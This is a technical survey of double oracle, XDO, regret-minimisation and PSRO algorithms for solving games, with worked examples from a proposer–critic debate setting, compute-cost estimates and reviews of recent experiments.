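In games with several moves, double oracle wastes effort because it treats each complete plan as a single item. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2021) give an example in *XDO* with two games of rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 chooses which one to play, both players learn the choice, and then both move. Player 2 has nine strategies, since each must name a move for both games. They ran double oracle with exact best responses from 150 random starts, and in 122 of them player 2's population grew to all nine. Three would have been enough, because an equal mix of rock in both games, paper in both and scissors in both is an equilibrium strategy. With ten games, player 2 would have 59,049 strategies, and three would still be enough.

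If player 2's population contains "rock in game 1, paper in game 2" and "scissors in game 1, rock in game 2", player 2 can choose only between those two plans in an ordinary restricted game. Player 2 can't play rock in both games, even though each of those moves appears in one of the plans. The variants below allow such recombination. They rely on *information sets*, groups of positions that a player can't tell apart when choosing a move. The number of strategies is exponential in the number of information sets.

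Bošanský and colleagues restrict *sequences*, meaning ordered lists of one player's own actions, instead of whole strategies. Their algorithm solves the restricted game with a linear program whose size is proportional to the game tree, finds each player's best response in the full tree, and adds the sequences that the response uses. Two complications arise because a sequence doesn't cover every situation:

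- The restricted solution may be silent about parts of the full game. Each player therefore has a *default strategy*, such as taking the first legal action, which fills the gaps.
- Play can reach a position where the player to move has no allowed action. In a debate, the critic might have a new objection to which the proposer's allowed sequences contain no reply. The algorithm temporarily ends the game there and gives the proposer the payoff from using the default reply against a critic who responds as well as possible.

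That temporary payoff never overstates what the proposer could get. If the algorithm used zero instead, it could overvalue the position, never look for a reply, and stop at a wrong answer. Bošanský and colleagues give a small game where this happens. They also prove that, with the cautious payoff, the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds at an exact equilibrium of the full game.

One test of double oracle used a border-patrol game, in which an evader crosses a graph while two patrol units look for tracks. On one graph, the linear program for the whole game took 352 seconds, and the fastest version of double oracle took 21. Its final restricted game contained 13% of the evader's sequences and 0.25% of the patrol's. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where players can't see each other's marks, the game tree has about a billion nodes, and the full linear program ran out of memory. Double oracle solved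 the game in five to six hours using less than 1% of each player's sequences. With promising moves listed first, which also improved the default strategy, the fastest version took two hours.

The fastest version usually computed a best response for only one player per round, the one whose bound was further from the current value. On the border-patrol graph it needed 209 searches, while the standard version needed 374 (two in each of 187 rounds). The change takes little effort and is useful when searches take most of the running time.

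Double oracle did less well on simplified poker, where it was often slower than the full linear program, although it could solve versions for which the linear program ran out of memory. Bošanský and colleagues enlarged the poker game by allowing either more raises or more bet sizes. Both changes shrank the equilibrium's support to about 2.5% of sequences. However, double oracle coped much better with more raises, which make the game longer, than with more bet sizes, which make it wider. They conjecture that in long games a single best response adds several useful actions at once. So small support alone did not predict speed in their experiments either.

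Extensive-form double oracle (XDO), from McAleer and colleagues, keeps a population of complete strategies. At each information set, the restricted game allows any action that some strategy in the population would take there. Every round before the last must add a new action somewhere, so the number of rounds is at most the number of information sets, counting final positions. For the critic who reads a ten-bit message and replies yes or no, the known upper bound on rounds is about 2^1024 for ordinary double oracle and a few thousand for XDO.

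XDO often finishes in fewer rounds than its upper limit. In one family of games, chance selects one of k matching-pennies games with n actions each, and XDO finishes within 2n rounds whatever k is. With n = 3 and k = 10, XDO needs at most 6 rounds, while the proven upper limit for ordinary double oracle is 118,098. McAleer and colleagues also proved that some versions of this game with slightly altered payoffs take ordinary double oracle at least k(n − 1) + 1 rounds, which is 21 here. In Leduc poker, a small benchmark game, XDO was less exploitable after 7 rounds than ordinary double oracle was after 150.

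Fewer rounds don't always mean less work. XDO's restricted game is larger than a payoff table for the same population, and if the population covers the whole tree, solving it is as hard as solving the original game. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) examines how much computation it takes to solve the restricted games with the usual iterative method, which approaches the equilibrium gradually. XDO halves its error tolerance each time the method meets it, and each halving requires about four times as many iterations. The tenth stage therefore needs about 260,000 times as many iterations as the first. Since there can be as many stages as information sets, the total work can be exponential in the worst case even though the number of rounds is not.

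Both variants also require much more information about the game than ordinary double oracle, which needs only an oracle and the payoff of one strategy against another. They need the legal actions at every information set and the positions that each player can't distinguish, and they assume that players never forget what they have seen or done. Computing an exact best response requires searching the game tree, including the probabilities of chance events. In a natural-language debate, every possible transcript leads to a different information set, so a limit on rounds that grows linearly with the number of information sets is still too high to be useful. McAleer and colleagues also built a neural version in which each action is a choice of which trained model from the population makes the next move, so nobody has to list sentences. They acknowledge that it has no guarantee in practice, because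 current learning methods don't guarantee approximate best responses.

### What any algorithm can do with exact best responses

A different algorithm might use the same oracles more efficiently. The standard way to study this is through *regret*, which compares what a player earned over T games with what the best single strategy would have earned against the same opponents:

regret = max over i of Σₜ u(i, yₜ) − Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ),

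where xₜ and yₜ are the two players' mixes in game t, u is the player's payoff, and i ranges over all of the player's strategies. Dividing by T gives average regret. In a zero-sum game the payoffs the two players received cancel out, as they do in the formula for exploitability. The exploitability of the players' average mixes is therefore exactly the sum of their average regrets, and two players with low regret have found an approximate equilibrium.

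Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, studied how quickly an algorithm can approximate an equilibrium when each player has N strategies and an exact best-response oracle that answers in one unit of time. They proved that, in games with payoffs between 0 and 1, no algorithm can reliably get within 1/4 of the equilibrium payoff in less than about √N time. They also found an algorithm that reaches an ε-equilibrium in about √N/ε² time, so the √N limit is essentially exact. Without oracles, the time grows in proportion to N, so oracles help considerably, but √N is still about 10^45 when N = 2^300. The lower bound also applies to double oracle, since r rounds take time polynomial in r.

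Hazan and Koren's proof uses a problem that David Aldous studied in 1983, in which a searcher looks for the lowest point of a function with a tool that finds a better neighbour of any given point. Some functions take a very long time to minimise even with this tool. They constructed a zero-sum game in which a best response helps no more than one use of the tool. The bigger-number game is similar, because each call to the oracle reveals only the next number up.

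Hazan and Koren's algorithm combines random guessing with climbing. The bigger-number game with a million numbers shows why this helps. If we draw 1,024 numbers at random and put them in both starting populations, the largest will typically be about 1,000 below the top, so double oracle finishes in about 1,000 rounds instead of hundreds of thousands. Games in general need a more elaborate method because the strategy that has done best so far can change many times. The algorithm therefore has to keep track of the recent leaders.

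The limit applies to games with no known structure. In the robot problem, a path's payoff is a sum over its cells, so a few thousand numbers determine the payoff of every path. Hazan and Koren note that fast methods with exact oracles have existed for years for such linear payoffs. Nobody has shown that the judge's verdicts on debate transcripts have similar structure.

### Random bonuses

A stronger kind of oracle avoids the limit. It adds a random bonus to the total payoff of every strategy and returns the strategy with the highest sum. The method that calls this oracle once per game is *follow-the-perturbed-leader*, and its best-known form comes from Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala in 2005.

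Matching pennies shows what the bonuses do. Suppose Even always shows the side that Odd has shown more often so far. Odd can predict this and show the other side, so Even loses every game. Odd ends up showing heads and tails about equally often, so Even would have won about half the games by always showing heads. Even's regret after T games is therefore about T. If Even adds random bonuses to the tallies for heads and tails before comparing them, Odd can't predict the choice when the tallies are close.

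For payoffs between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues give the resulting bound on expected regret as O(√(T ln N)), which omits a constant factor. Average regret therefore falls like √(ln N / T), so the number of strategies N now matters only through its logarithm. With N = 2^300, ln N is about 208, and reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 21,000 games if the constant is ignored.

The theorem assumes a stronger oracle, one that can find the best strategy after random bonuses are added to all N strategies, including those nobody has ever played. An exact best-response oracle can't efficiently simulate this in general, because that would contradict Hazan and Koren's lower bound. In the robot problem, a program can add the bonuses to the cells of the map and run the same shortest-path search. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for a language model asked to find the best argument.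 Hazan (2023), in *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, a talk on joint work with Chen, suggested that an AI system might supply an approximate best response with some randomness, which could be added to the judge's probabilities or the debater's outputs.

Chen and colleagues' own theorem concerns a second kind of regret, *internal regret*, which is what a player could have gained by replacing every use of one strategy i with another strategy k. If both players have low internal regret, their joint play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, a distribution over pairs of strategies in which neither player can gain by deviating after learning only their own strategy in the pair. The paper's algorithm keeps both kinds of regret at O(√(T ln N)) at once, provided it has an oracle that returns the best replacement rule after random bonuses are added.

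A zero-sum debate doesn't need the extra property, since ordinary regret is enough for an equilibrium, as Chen and colleagues point out. The property matters more for formats in which both debaters can win or lose together. Achieving it also takes many oracle calls, about T log(T/δ) per game, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 21,000 games and δ = 0.01, that is roughly 300,000 calls per game and six billion in total, before counting constant factors. In December 2023 Hazan called the algorithm "not yet practical" but hoped its ideas would improve debate.

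### The debate experiment

Chen and colleagues also tried adding noise to debates between language models, in December 2023 and January 2024. They used 100 questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. All came from the easier part, because their model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, did poorly on the harder part. One copy of the model argued for the correct answer, another argued for the most tempting wrong answer, and a third judged without seeing the passage. Debates ran for up to five rounds. After each round, the judge gave the debaters feedback and assigned a probability to each answer. These probabilities served as the debaters' rewards.

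In the control condition, all three copies always chose their most likely next word. One variation added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2, to the probabilities each debater saw. Another had the debaters sample their words at random, and a third did both. Every variation raised the share of questions the judge answered correctly, and the combination raised it most (p = 0.045, one-tailed). The judge also abstained less often with the combination (p = 0.035).

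The evidence for even this narrow result is weak. Chen and colleagues compared three variations with the control, and a Bonferroni correction for the three comparisons raises the first p-value to 0.135. The judge also almost always let the debate run to the last round and gave probabilities near one half until then, so most of the feedback contained little information that noise could disrupt.

The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because nobody trained a model. The debaters didn't learn from one question to the next, so there was no sequence of improving strategies whose regret could be measured. The noise was also different. In the theorem, every possible strategy gets a bonus before the search for the best one, whereas the experiment's noise changed one number in a debater's prompt or the choice of the next word. Noisier debaters might help a GPT-3.5 judge for reasons unrelated to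 regret, such as producing more varied arguments.

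## Policy-space response oracles: trained policies and simulated payoffs

Double oracle requires an exact best response and the exact payoff for any two strategies. Neither is available in a debate between language models. PSRO keeps the loop of double oracle but approximates both. In Lanctot and colleagues' design, each strategy is a neural network trained by RL, called a *policy*, and each payoff is an average over simulated matches.

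### The algorithm line by line

For a game between a proposer and a critic, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start each population with a single policy. Lanctot and colleagues use one that acts at random.
2. Play matches between every pair of policies and record the average results. This table is the restricted game.
3. Give each player a *meta-strategy*, which is a mix over its population. With one policy each, the mix is trivial.
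4. Train a new proposer policy by RL against frozen critics, drawing one from the critic's meta-strategy for each episode.
5. Train a new critic policy in the same way against the proposer's meta-strategy.
6. Add both new policies to the populations.
7. Play matches to fill in the missing entries of the table.
8. Pass the table to a *meta-strategy solver*, a rule that turns payoffs into a new mix for each player. Return to step 4.

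The output is the last pair of mixes. To use its mix, a player draws one policy at the start of a game and keeps it to the end.

| | Double oracle | PSRO |
|---|---|---|
| A row or column of the table | a strategy written out in full | a trained policy |
| A payoff | computed exactly | averaged over simulated matches |
| The oracle | an exact search | RL for a limited number of episodes |
| The mix to respond to | an equilibrium, from a linear program | whatever the meta-strategy solver returns |
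| The end of a run | no new response, or a small enough gap | a fixed number of rounds, or a small estimated gap |

The last row changes as a result of the changes in the other rows. A newly trained network is almost never identical to an earlier one, so the algorithm can't rely on stopping when the oracle returns no new response. The gap is only an estimate because the oracle may miss the best response.

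In step 4 the learner isn't told which opponent it has drawn. If the critic's mix is five-eighths generic check (G) and three-eighths targeted check (S), the proposer meets G in about five of every eight episodes and has to choose its answer before it sees which check is coming. In longer games, a policy with memory can work out which opponent it is facing from the opponent's early moves and adapt.

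### Older methods as special cases

Step 8 can use any solver, so PSRO includes several older methods. These methods differ in the weights they give to the opponent's policies, listed from oldest to newest and ending with the one the opponent is currently training. The example column below assumes that the critic learned S first and G second, and that the proposer's population contains honesty (H) and the subtle lie (L2).

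| Method | Weights on the opponent's policies | What the new proposer learns in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent RL | all on the policy now in training | depends on what the new critic is doing at the time |
| Iterated best response | all on the newest finished policy | faces only G, so it learns L2, which wins 0.9 |
| Fictitious play | equal on all finished policies | faces G and S equally, so it learns H, which wins 0.6 against L2's 0.5 |
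| Double oracle | an equilibrium of the restricted game | faces S at least 3/8 of the time, so nothing beats H's 0.6 |

*Self-play*, in which a policy trains against itself, is independent RL in a symmetric game where both players share one network. Wellman and colleagues use the same term for iterated best response in a symmetric game, so a paper may mean either.

Iterated best response can cycle. In matching pennies, if both players start with heads and each responds to the other's last choice, Odd switches to tails, Even follows, Odd switches back, and after four rounds both are playing heads again. Fictitious play and double oracle avoid this by keeping old policies in the training mix, although double oracle leaves out any that the equilibrium doesn't use.

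### Policies that suit only their training partners

Lanctot and colleagues' first experiments concerned independent RL, where both players learn at once. They suspected that such policies adapt to their particular partner and do badly with anyone else. To measure this, they repeated the same training run several times, changing only the random seed. They then paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run and recorded the two players' total reward, averaged over 100 episodes. Some of these pairs had trained together and the rest were strangers. *Joint-policy correlation* shows up as a loss of reward between strangers:

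loss = (average for partners − average for strangers) / average for partners.

The games take place on a grid where each player sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. In laser tag, a player scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light, which sends the other player back to a starting point. In gathering, the players collect apples. In pathfind, each player earns a point once both reach their destinations.

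The comparison is with a parallel version of PSRO called Deep Cognitive Hierarchies. Ordinary PSRO trains one generation of policies after another, and each new policy may have to relearn basic skills from scratch. The parallel version fixes the number of levels in advance and trains the policies for all levels at the same time. Each policy faces a mix of the opponent's policies from its own level and below, and its training process regularly loads the latest copies of these from a shared disk. The copies are slightly out of date, so the method only approximates PSRO. It also estimates the mixes from the games it plays, without storing a payoff table. The results for ten levels were:

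| Game and map | Independent RL: partners | Independent RL: strangers | Loss | Parallel PSRO: partners | Parallel PSRO: strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
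| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | below 0 |

The losses are those the paper reports, although for small3 its averages imply about 61% and 13% instead. The improvement is large either way. The loss from independent RL grows with the size of the map, as the players see less of it. Gathering and pathfind show almost no loss, presumably because neither game requires much response to the other player. In pathfind, parallel PSRO earned about a sixth less than independent RL even when players were paired with the partners they trained with, so broader training can reduce reward when there is nothing to gain from it.

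Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On small4, three levels cut the loss from 71.7% to 24.6%, five levels to 15.6% and ten to 15.0%. When Lanctot and colleagues tested the top-level policy without the mix, the loss rose to 14.7% on small2 and 27% on small3, which they take as evidence that the mix matters when the policies are used. On small4, however, the loss fell to 11.8%.

Laser tag isn't zero-sum, and these figures measure total reward rather than exploitability, so they show how well policies cope with unfamiliar partners but not how badly a determined opponent could beat them. They suggest that in debate training, a critic trained alongside a single proposer may learn to catch only that proposer's mistakes.

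### Exploitability in poker

The second set of experiments used Leduc poker, which has six cards and two rounds of betting. The game is small enough for a program to compute exact best responses and therefore exact exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues ran PSRO for up to 20 rounds, increasing the training from 25,000 to 250,000 episodes a round. They compared it with neural fictitious self-play, an RL version of fictitious play.

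The exploitability of PSRO and its parallel version fell faster at first than that of neural fictitious self-play, but their progress then stalled and they ended up more exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues believe that neural fictitious self-play learned a more accurate mixture deep in the game tree, which matters in poker, while PSRO mixes only once, when it draws a complete policy. Extensive-form double oracle removes this limitation by mixing at every information set.

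The order was reversed against fixed opponents. PSRO and its parallel version won more against a random player and two versions of a strong poker strategy, probably because their training rewards finding and exploiting an opponent's weaknesses. Their solvers give every policy in the population at least a minimum weight, which a parameter γ controls. Of the values tried, γ = 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability, but γ = 0.1 gave the best results against the fixed opponents. Results against fixed opponents are therefore a poor guide to exploitability, even when choosing between two settings of the same algorithm.

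### What the payoff table costs

Training is only part of the compute, because steps 2 and 7 also require enough matches to fill the table. With k policies a side, the table has k² entries, and adding one policy to each side adds (k + 1)² − k² = 2k + 1 more. Going from 20 to 21 policies a side adds 41 entries.

The number of matches per entry depends on the accuracy required. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of m independent matches misses the true payoff by more than η with probability at most 2·exp(−2mη²). A table with 400 entries gives 400 chances of a miss. To keep the probability of any miss below 5%, it is enough that

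400 × 2·exp(−2mη²) ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ ln(16,000) / (2η²).

At η = 0.02 this gives about 12,100 matches per entry, or 4.8 million for the table. Here is the same calculation for other sizes and errors:

| Policies a side | Error on every entry | Matches per entry | Matches in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 8,600 | 0.2 million |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1,900 | 0.8 million |
| 20 | 0.02 | 12,100 | 4.8 million |
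| 20 | 0.01 | 48,400 | 19.4 million |
| 40 | 0.02 | 13,800 | 22.1 million |

Halving the error requires four times as many matches. Doubling both populations requires slightly more than four times as many, almost entirely because the table has four times as many entries. In a debate game, each match requires several language model calls and a verdict. With a judge that votes eight times on each answer, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the table for 20 policies per side would take nearly 39 million votes, far more than human judges could provide.

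Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, proved that if every entry in the estimated payoff table is within η of the truth, then at an equilibrium of that table no player can gain more than 2η in the true game by switching to another strategy in the table. Suppose the proposer switches to another policy in its population. That policy's true payoff is at most η above its estimate, which is no higher than the estimated payoff of the proposer's current mix, because the mixes are an equilibrium of the estimated table. The current mix's estimated payoff is at most η above its true payoff, so the proposer gains at most 2η. In a zero-sum game, the two players' gains add up to at most 2η, because if v is the value of the estimated table, no proposer policy in the table truly wins more than v + η against the critic's mix, and no critic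 policy in the table holds the proposer's mix below v − η.

An error of 0.02 in estimated win rates can have a larger effect on honesty. In the debate game, honesty's true win rate is 0.6 against both checks. Suppose the matches give estimates of 0.58 against G and 0.62 against S, and the other entries are exact. Under these estimates, the critic does better with G against an honest proposer, but the subtle lie wins 0.9 against G. In the equilibrium of the estimated table, the critic plays S with probability 8/21 and the proposer tells the subtle lie with probability 1/21. The loss in payoffs is small, as the theorem guarantees, and the critic could gain only about 0.024 by switching to S. But the proposer lies in nearly 5% of its answers, while its only equilibrium strategy in the true game is to always be honest.

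Running more debates makes the lie rarer but doesn't rule it out. Honesty has the same true win rate against both checks, so the estimate for G will fall below the estimate for S by chance about half the time, however many debates are run. With 12,100 debates per entry, the two estimates typically differ by about 0.006, and the proposer lies in less than 1% of its answers. With 100 debates per entry, they typically differ by 0.07, and it lies in about 8%. Sampling error may therefore explain why a solution puts a small weight on a dishonest policy, or why it puts none.

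Wellman and colleagues describe several ways to spend fewer matches:

- **Use the variance.** Hoeffding's inequality assumes that results vary as much as possible. Bennett's inequality takes their actual variance into account. It helps little in debates that someone simply wins or loses, because a win rate of 0.6 has almost the highest possible variance, and the 20-policy table would still need about 11,900 matches per entry. If every win rate were close to 0.9 or 0.1, about 4,700 would do.
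- **Stop sampling entries that can't matter.** A few hundred debates are enough to show that the crude lie, which wins 0.2, has no place in an equilibrium where honesty wins 0.6.
- **Correct for luck.** In a simulated supply-chain game that took seven processor-hours per match, researchers adjusted each result for how strong customer demand had been, which cut the required simulation by up to half. The difficulty of the question could play the same role in a debate.
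- **Estimate the error afterwards.** *Bootstrapping* draws new samples, with replacement, from the recorded matches, rebuilds the table many times and checks how much a player could gain in each version. In a small auction game with 20 matches per entry, the general formula could promise only that the entries were within about 5.6 of the truth. Bootstrapping put the possible gain below 0.72 with 95% confidence, and the true figure was 0.01.

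All of these methods measure the error in payoffs between policies already in the populations, so they can't detect a better policy that training never found.

### Training both players on the same games

Several methods reduce the work of training the responses themselves. Pipeline PSRO, which produced the Barrage Stratego results, trains several policies at once and adjusts their order as training proceeds. Other methods replace some of the simulation with a learned model of the game, or store all the policies in one network so that a new policy starts with the skills of the old ones. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, point out that all of these still run a separate training process for each player in every round. The games that train the new proposer therefore don't help train the new critic.

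Their *joint experience best response* collects one set of games in which all players use their current mixes, then learns a response for every player from those games. This halves the number of training episodes for two players, and the reduction is larger with more players. But the games only include play from the current mixes. Suppose the proposer's mix in the debate game is always H and the critic's is always S. Nobody lies in the recorded games, so the proposer can't learn from them how well lying would work, and the critic can't practice catching lies. Learning from a fixed set of records is called *offline* RL, and it can go wrong in situations the records rarely cover.

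Bighashdel and colleagues tested three remedies:

- A *conservative* version copies the current mix wherever the data contain too few examples and only tries to improve elsewhere.
- An *exploring* version makes each player depart from its mix with probability δ while the games are being recorded. The player either moves at random or follows the response it is currently learning.
- A *hybrid* version uses the shared data in most rounds and trains each player separately every k-th round.

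The experiments ran for 100 rounds, with 10,000 training episodes per response. In Kuhn poker, which has only a handful of situations, the basic method stayed close to ordinary PSRO. In Leduc poker it stalled at a higher exploitability. Exploring towards the response in training nearly matched ordinary PSRO with one million episodes instead of two million. Adding separate training every tenth round closed the remaining gap and brought the total to about 1.1 million. The conservative version did worse than this, even though the experimenters picked its best threshold afresh in every round, which a real user could not do. In three simulated environments with continuous movement, exploring towards the response also did about as well as ordinary PSRO, judged by the best of three newly trained opponents.

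The episode counts don't include the simulations needed to fill the payoff table, which has about 10,000 entries after 100 rounds. When payoffs come from simulation, filling the table could easily take more compute than the training.

For the exploring version, a theorem shows that if each player finds a response within ε of the best one against the perturbed mixes, the final mixes are an (ε + 2Rδ)-Nash equilibrium, where R is the range of the payoffs. For win rates R is 1, so δ = 0.1 adds 0.2 to the possible gain from deviating. The experiments worked best at δ = 0.5, where the bound allows a gain of the entire range, so it guarantees nothing. The proof sketch also treats exploration as a small change to the mix over whole strategies, while the method explores at every move. At δ = 0.1, a player who makes ten moves explores at least once in 65% of games, so the bound looks optimistic for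 long games. Bighashdel and colleagues stress that a fixed set of games may not contain enough to find a good response.

### Language models that write the policies

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the RL oracle with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that writes each new policy as a computer program. The rest of the loop is unchanged. In each of 20 rounds, an equilibrium solver finds a mix over the programs written so far. The language model receives the rules of the game, instructions for the program's format, and either the source code of the opponents in the mix or a description of how they play. It then writes a program to beat them.

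They compared three versions of this oracle. The simplest takes the model's first attempt. If that program is losing against the mix, the second version sends the model its score and prompts it to try again, up to ten times. The third uses AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search in which language models modify programs and higher-scoring variants are more likely to be modified again.

One test was 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of 43 programs from past competitions. The other was 100 hands of Leduc poker against three opponents: one that always calls, one that folds whenever it can, and a near-equilibrium strategy computed with CFR+, a standard poker-solving algorithm. The table gives the average winnings across all opponents and the largest loss to any one of them.

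| Method | Rock-paper-scissors: average | Worst loss | Poker: average | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Up to ten retries | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| First attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| PSRO with RL | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Language model choosing every move | 193.2 | 67.2 | – | – |
| CFR+ | – | – | 39.8 | 0.0 |

The programs did far better than PSRO with RL, but the RL version was easy to beat. It lost heavily, while a player who moves at random in rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average against every opponent. The language model that chose every move earned the most, but it needs 1,000 calls per game, while a finished program needs none. The programs needed information about the opponents, and without it the first attempts lost 614 points to their worst opponent instead of 67.

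The "worst loss" column covers only the opponents on the panel. In poker, the programs always lost most to the CFR+ strategy. An equilibrium strategy guarantees its player a minimum result but isn't designed to exploit mistakes. For example, always playing rock breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors but loses every round to paper. The loss of 4.4 to the CFR+ player is therefore weak evidence of how much an opponent trained against these programs could win. Hennes and colleagues also concede that the language model has probably seen strategies for rock-paper-scissors in its training data.

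Hennes and colleagues emphasise that people can read the policies. Their best rock-paper-scissors program combines 32 predictors of the opponent's next move and weights each predictor's vote by the fifth power of its recent score. Their best poker program estimates how often the opponent folds and uses this to calculate whether a raise would be profitable. Nobody could find such rules by inspecting a population of neural networks. It is unclear whether the approach extends to games with large observations, such as StarCraft, because the state of the game and the opponents' strategies have to fit into the model's context. A program that could argue about arbitrary questions would presumably have to call a language model, so much of its behaviour would not be in the readable code. The same limitation applies to earlier work on negotiation and debate that Hennes and colleagues mention, in which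 the response was a natural-language prompt for a model.

Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, applied the idea to a game whose two sides have different jobs, as in proposer–critic debate. One side writes programs that solve optimisation problems, such as packing items into bins or planning delivery routes. The other writes programs that generate difficult instances, and scores higher the further the solver's answer falls short of a reference value. Over eight rounds, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote new programs for both sides, each aimed at the opponent's current mix of programs. On three kinds of problem, the resulting solvers generalised better than solvers developed by the same search method on a fixed set of instances. A small share of the training instances always came from a fixed generator, to stop the solvers from specialising too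 early in the other side's latest instances.

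## Choosing which opponents to train against

The meta-strategy solver determines which opponents a new policy trains against. One option is to use an equilibrium of the restricted game. *Self-adaptive PSRO* (2024) lists three others: a correlated equilibrium, equal weights, and α-Rank, which weights policies by how common they would become over long-run play. The choice affects how quickly the population comes to include the strategies it needs, and in some games whether it ever includes them.

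### What an equilibrium mix leaves out

An equilibrium can put zero weight on most of a population. When double oracle finishes solving the debate game, the proposer's population contains honesty (H) and both lies (L1 and L2), but its equilibrium mix plays only H. A critic trained against that mix sees only honest answers, so its training doesn't favor the targeted check (S) over the generic one (G). If it starts as a copy of an older critic that had learned S, it may lose that skill.

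Lanctot and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues report ample evidence that responding to the equilibrium is not always the best way to find new strategies. Bighashdel and colleagues explain that a small restricted game contains little information about the full game, so its equilibrium can be a poor guide to which opponents matter.

A second complaint is that exploitability can rise between rounds, as it did in round 2 of the debate game. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) say in *Self-Play PSRO* that it can rise arbitrarily before the run converges. This matters in large games, where running PSRO until it converges is impractical.

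### Population exploitability

A rise in exploitability doesn't always mean that the population got worse. The solver may simply have picked a bad mix from a good population. *Population exploitability* separates the two by taking the lowest exploitability that any mix over the population can reach:

min over p, q of [ max over x of U(x, q) − min over y of U(p, y) ].

Here p and q are mixes over the two populations, while x and y range over every strategy in the full game.

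Take rock-paper-scissors, but let scissors beat paper by 2 points while the other wins are worth 1. Both players start with rock.

| Round | Each population | Restricted equilibrium | Its exploitability | Least exploitable mix | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | 2 | rock | 2 |
| 2 | rock, paper | paper | 4 | half rock, half paper | 1 |
| 3 | all three | ½ rock, ¼ paper, ¼ scissors | 0 | the same | 0 |

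In round 2, the current mix becomes twice as exploitable, even though the population becomes half as exploitable. The restricted game's equilibrium drops rock because rock is useful for beating scissors, which isn't in the restricted game yet.

Population exploitability cannot rise when a strategy is added, because every earlier mix is still available. Bighashdel and colleagues note that this holds for any solver, so it is not a reason to prefer a particular one. They also report a proposal to compare solvers by the population exploitability they achieve, since scoring each solver by its own mix can mislead. Like ordinary exploitability, population exploitability can only be estimated in large games.

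### Equal weights and minimum weights

The simplest way to keep old opponents in training is to weight them all equally, which turns PSRO into fictitious play. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) notes that fictitious play provably converges in zero-sum games, but in the worst case the number of iterations it needs grows exponentially with the size of the game.

The debate game shows one cause of the delay. Starting from L1 and G, with ties broken as before, the proposer adds L2 three times and then H in every later round. From round 4 on, exploitability in round n is 1.9/n, because the early lies stay in the mix and only become rarer. Reaching 0.01 takes 190 rounds, whereas double oracle reached zero in four. The rule also has to count repeated strategies each time they are added. If it gave equal weight to each distinct strategy, the proposer would lie two thirds of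 the time forever, and exploitability would stay at 0.3.

Lanctot and colleagues proposed a compromise solver, *projected replicator dynamics*. Replicator dynamics raises the share of any policy that earns more than the average and lowers the share of the rest. The projected version also keeps every policy's share at or above a minimum, which they varied in their poker experiments. Suppose the minimum is 5% in the debate game, so that the proposer plays H 90% of the time and each lie 5%. The critic now earns 0.04 more from S than from G, so it again has a reason to learn the targeted check. However, this proposer guarantees itself only 0.555 instead of 0.6. The user can avoid this loss by applying the minimum only during training and solving for an equilibrium before reporting a result.

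If the minimum is too high, the oracle can miss a strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both populations contain rock and paper, and each strategy must make up at least 40% of the training mix. Against 40% rock and 60% paper, paper earns 0.4 and scissors earns 0.2. The oracle returns paper, which is already in the population, so scissors never enters. A minimum that shrinks towards zero avoids this because the training mix then approaches the equilibrium.

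*Regularised replicator dynamics* gets a similar effect by running replicator dynamics in the restricted game only until no player could gain more than a set threshold by switching policies within that game. Stopping early leaves some weight on policies that the equilibrium would drop.

### Updating the mix in every round

Online Double Oracle never solves the restricted game. In each round, both players do the following:

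1. Play their current mixes.
2. Raise the weight of each policy in the population according to how well it would have done in that round, using the *multiplicative weights* rule.
3. Ask the oracle for a best response to the opponent's average play since the population last grew.
4. If the response is new, add it and reset all weights to equal.

For payoffs between 0 and 1, Dinh and colleagues prove that the players' average mixes are within

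√(k₁ ln k₁ / 2T) + √(k₂ ln k₂ / 2T)

of an equilibrium after T rounds, where k₁ and k₂ are the sizes of the final populations. The size of the full game doesn't appear. With 20 strategies a side, a tolerance of 0.1 takes about 12,000 rounds. Nobody knows k in advance, though, and in the worst case it is the number of strategies in the full game. The basic version also calls the oracle in every round, and 12,000 RL training runs are out of the question. A variant calls it less often, at the price of a looser bound.

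Dinh and colleagues tested Online Double Oracle on 15 games from an earlier benchmark, where it approached equilibrium faster than double oracle, fictitious play and plain multiplicative weights in almost all cases. Their double oracle solved each restricted game with the same gradual method, and they counted those steps, so much of its disadvantage comes from the steps spent solving restricted games. The poker results are more useful for someone whose main expense is training, because they counted oracle calls instead. Online Double Oracle reached lower exploitability than the PSRO methods on both Kuhn and Leduc poker.

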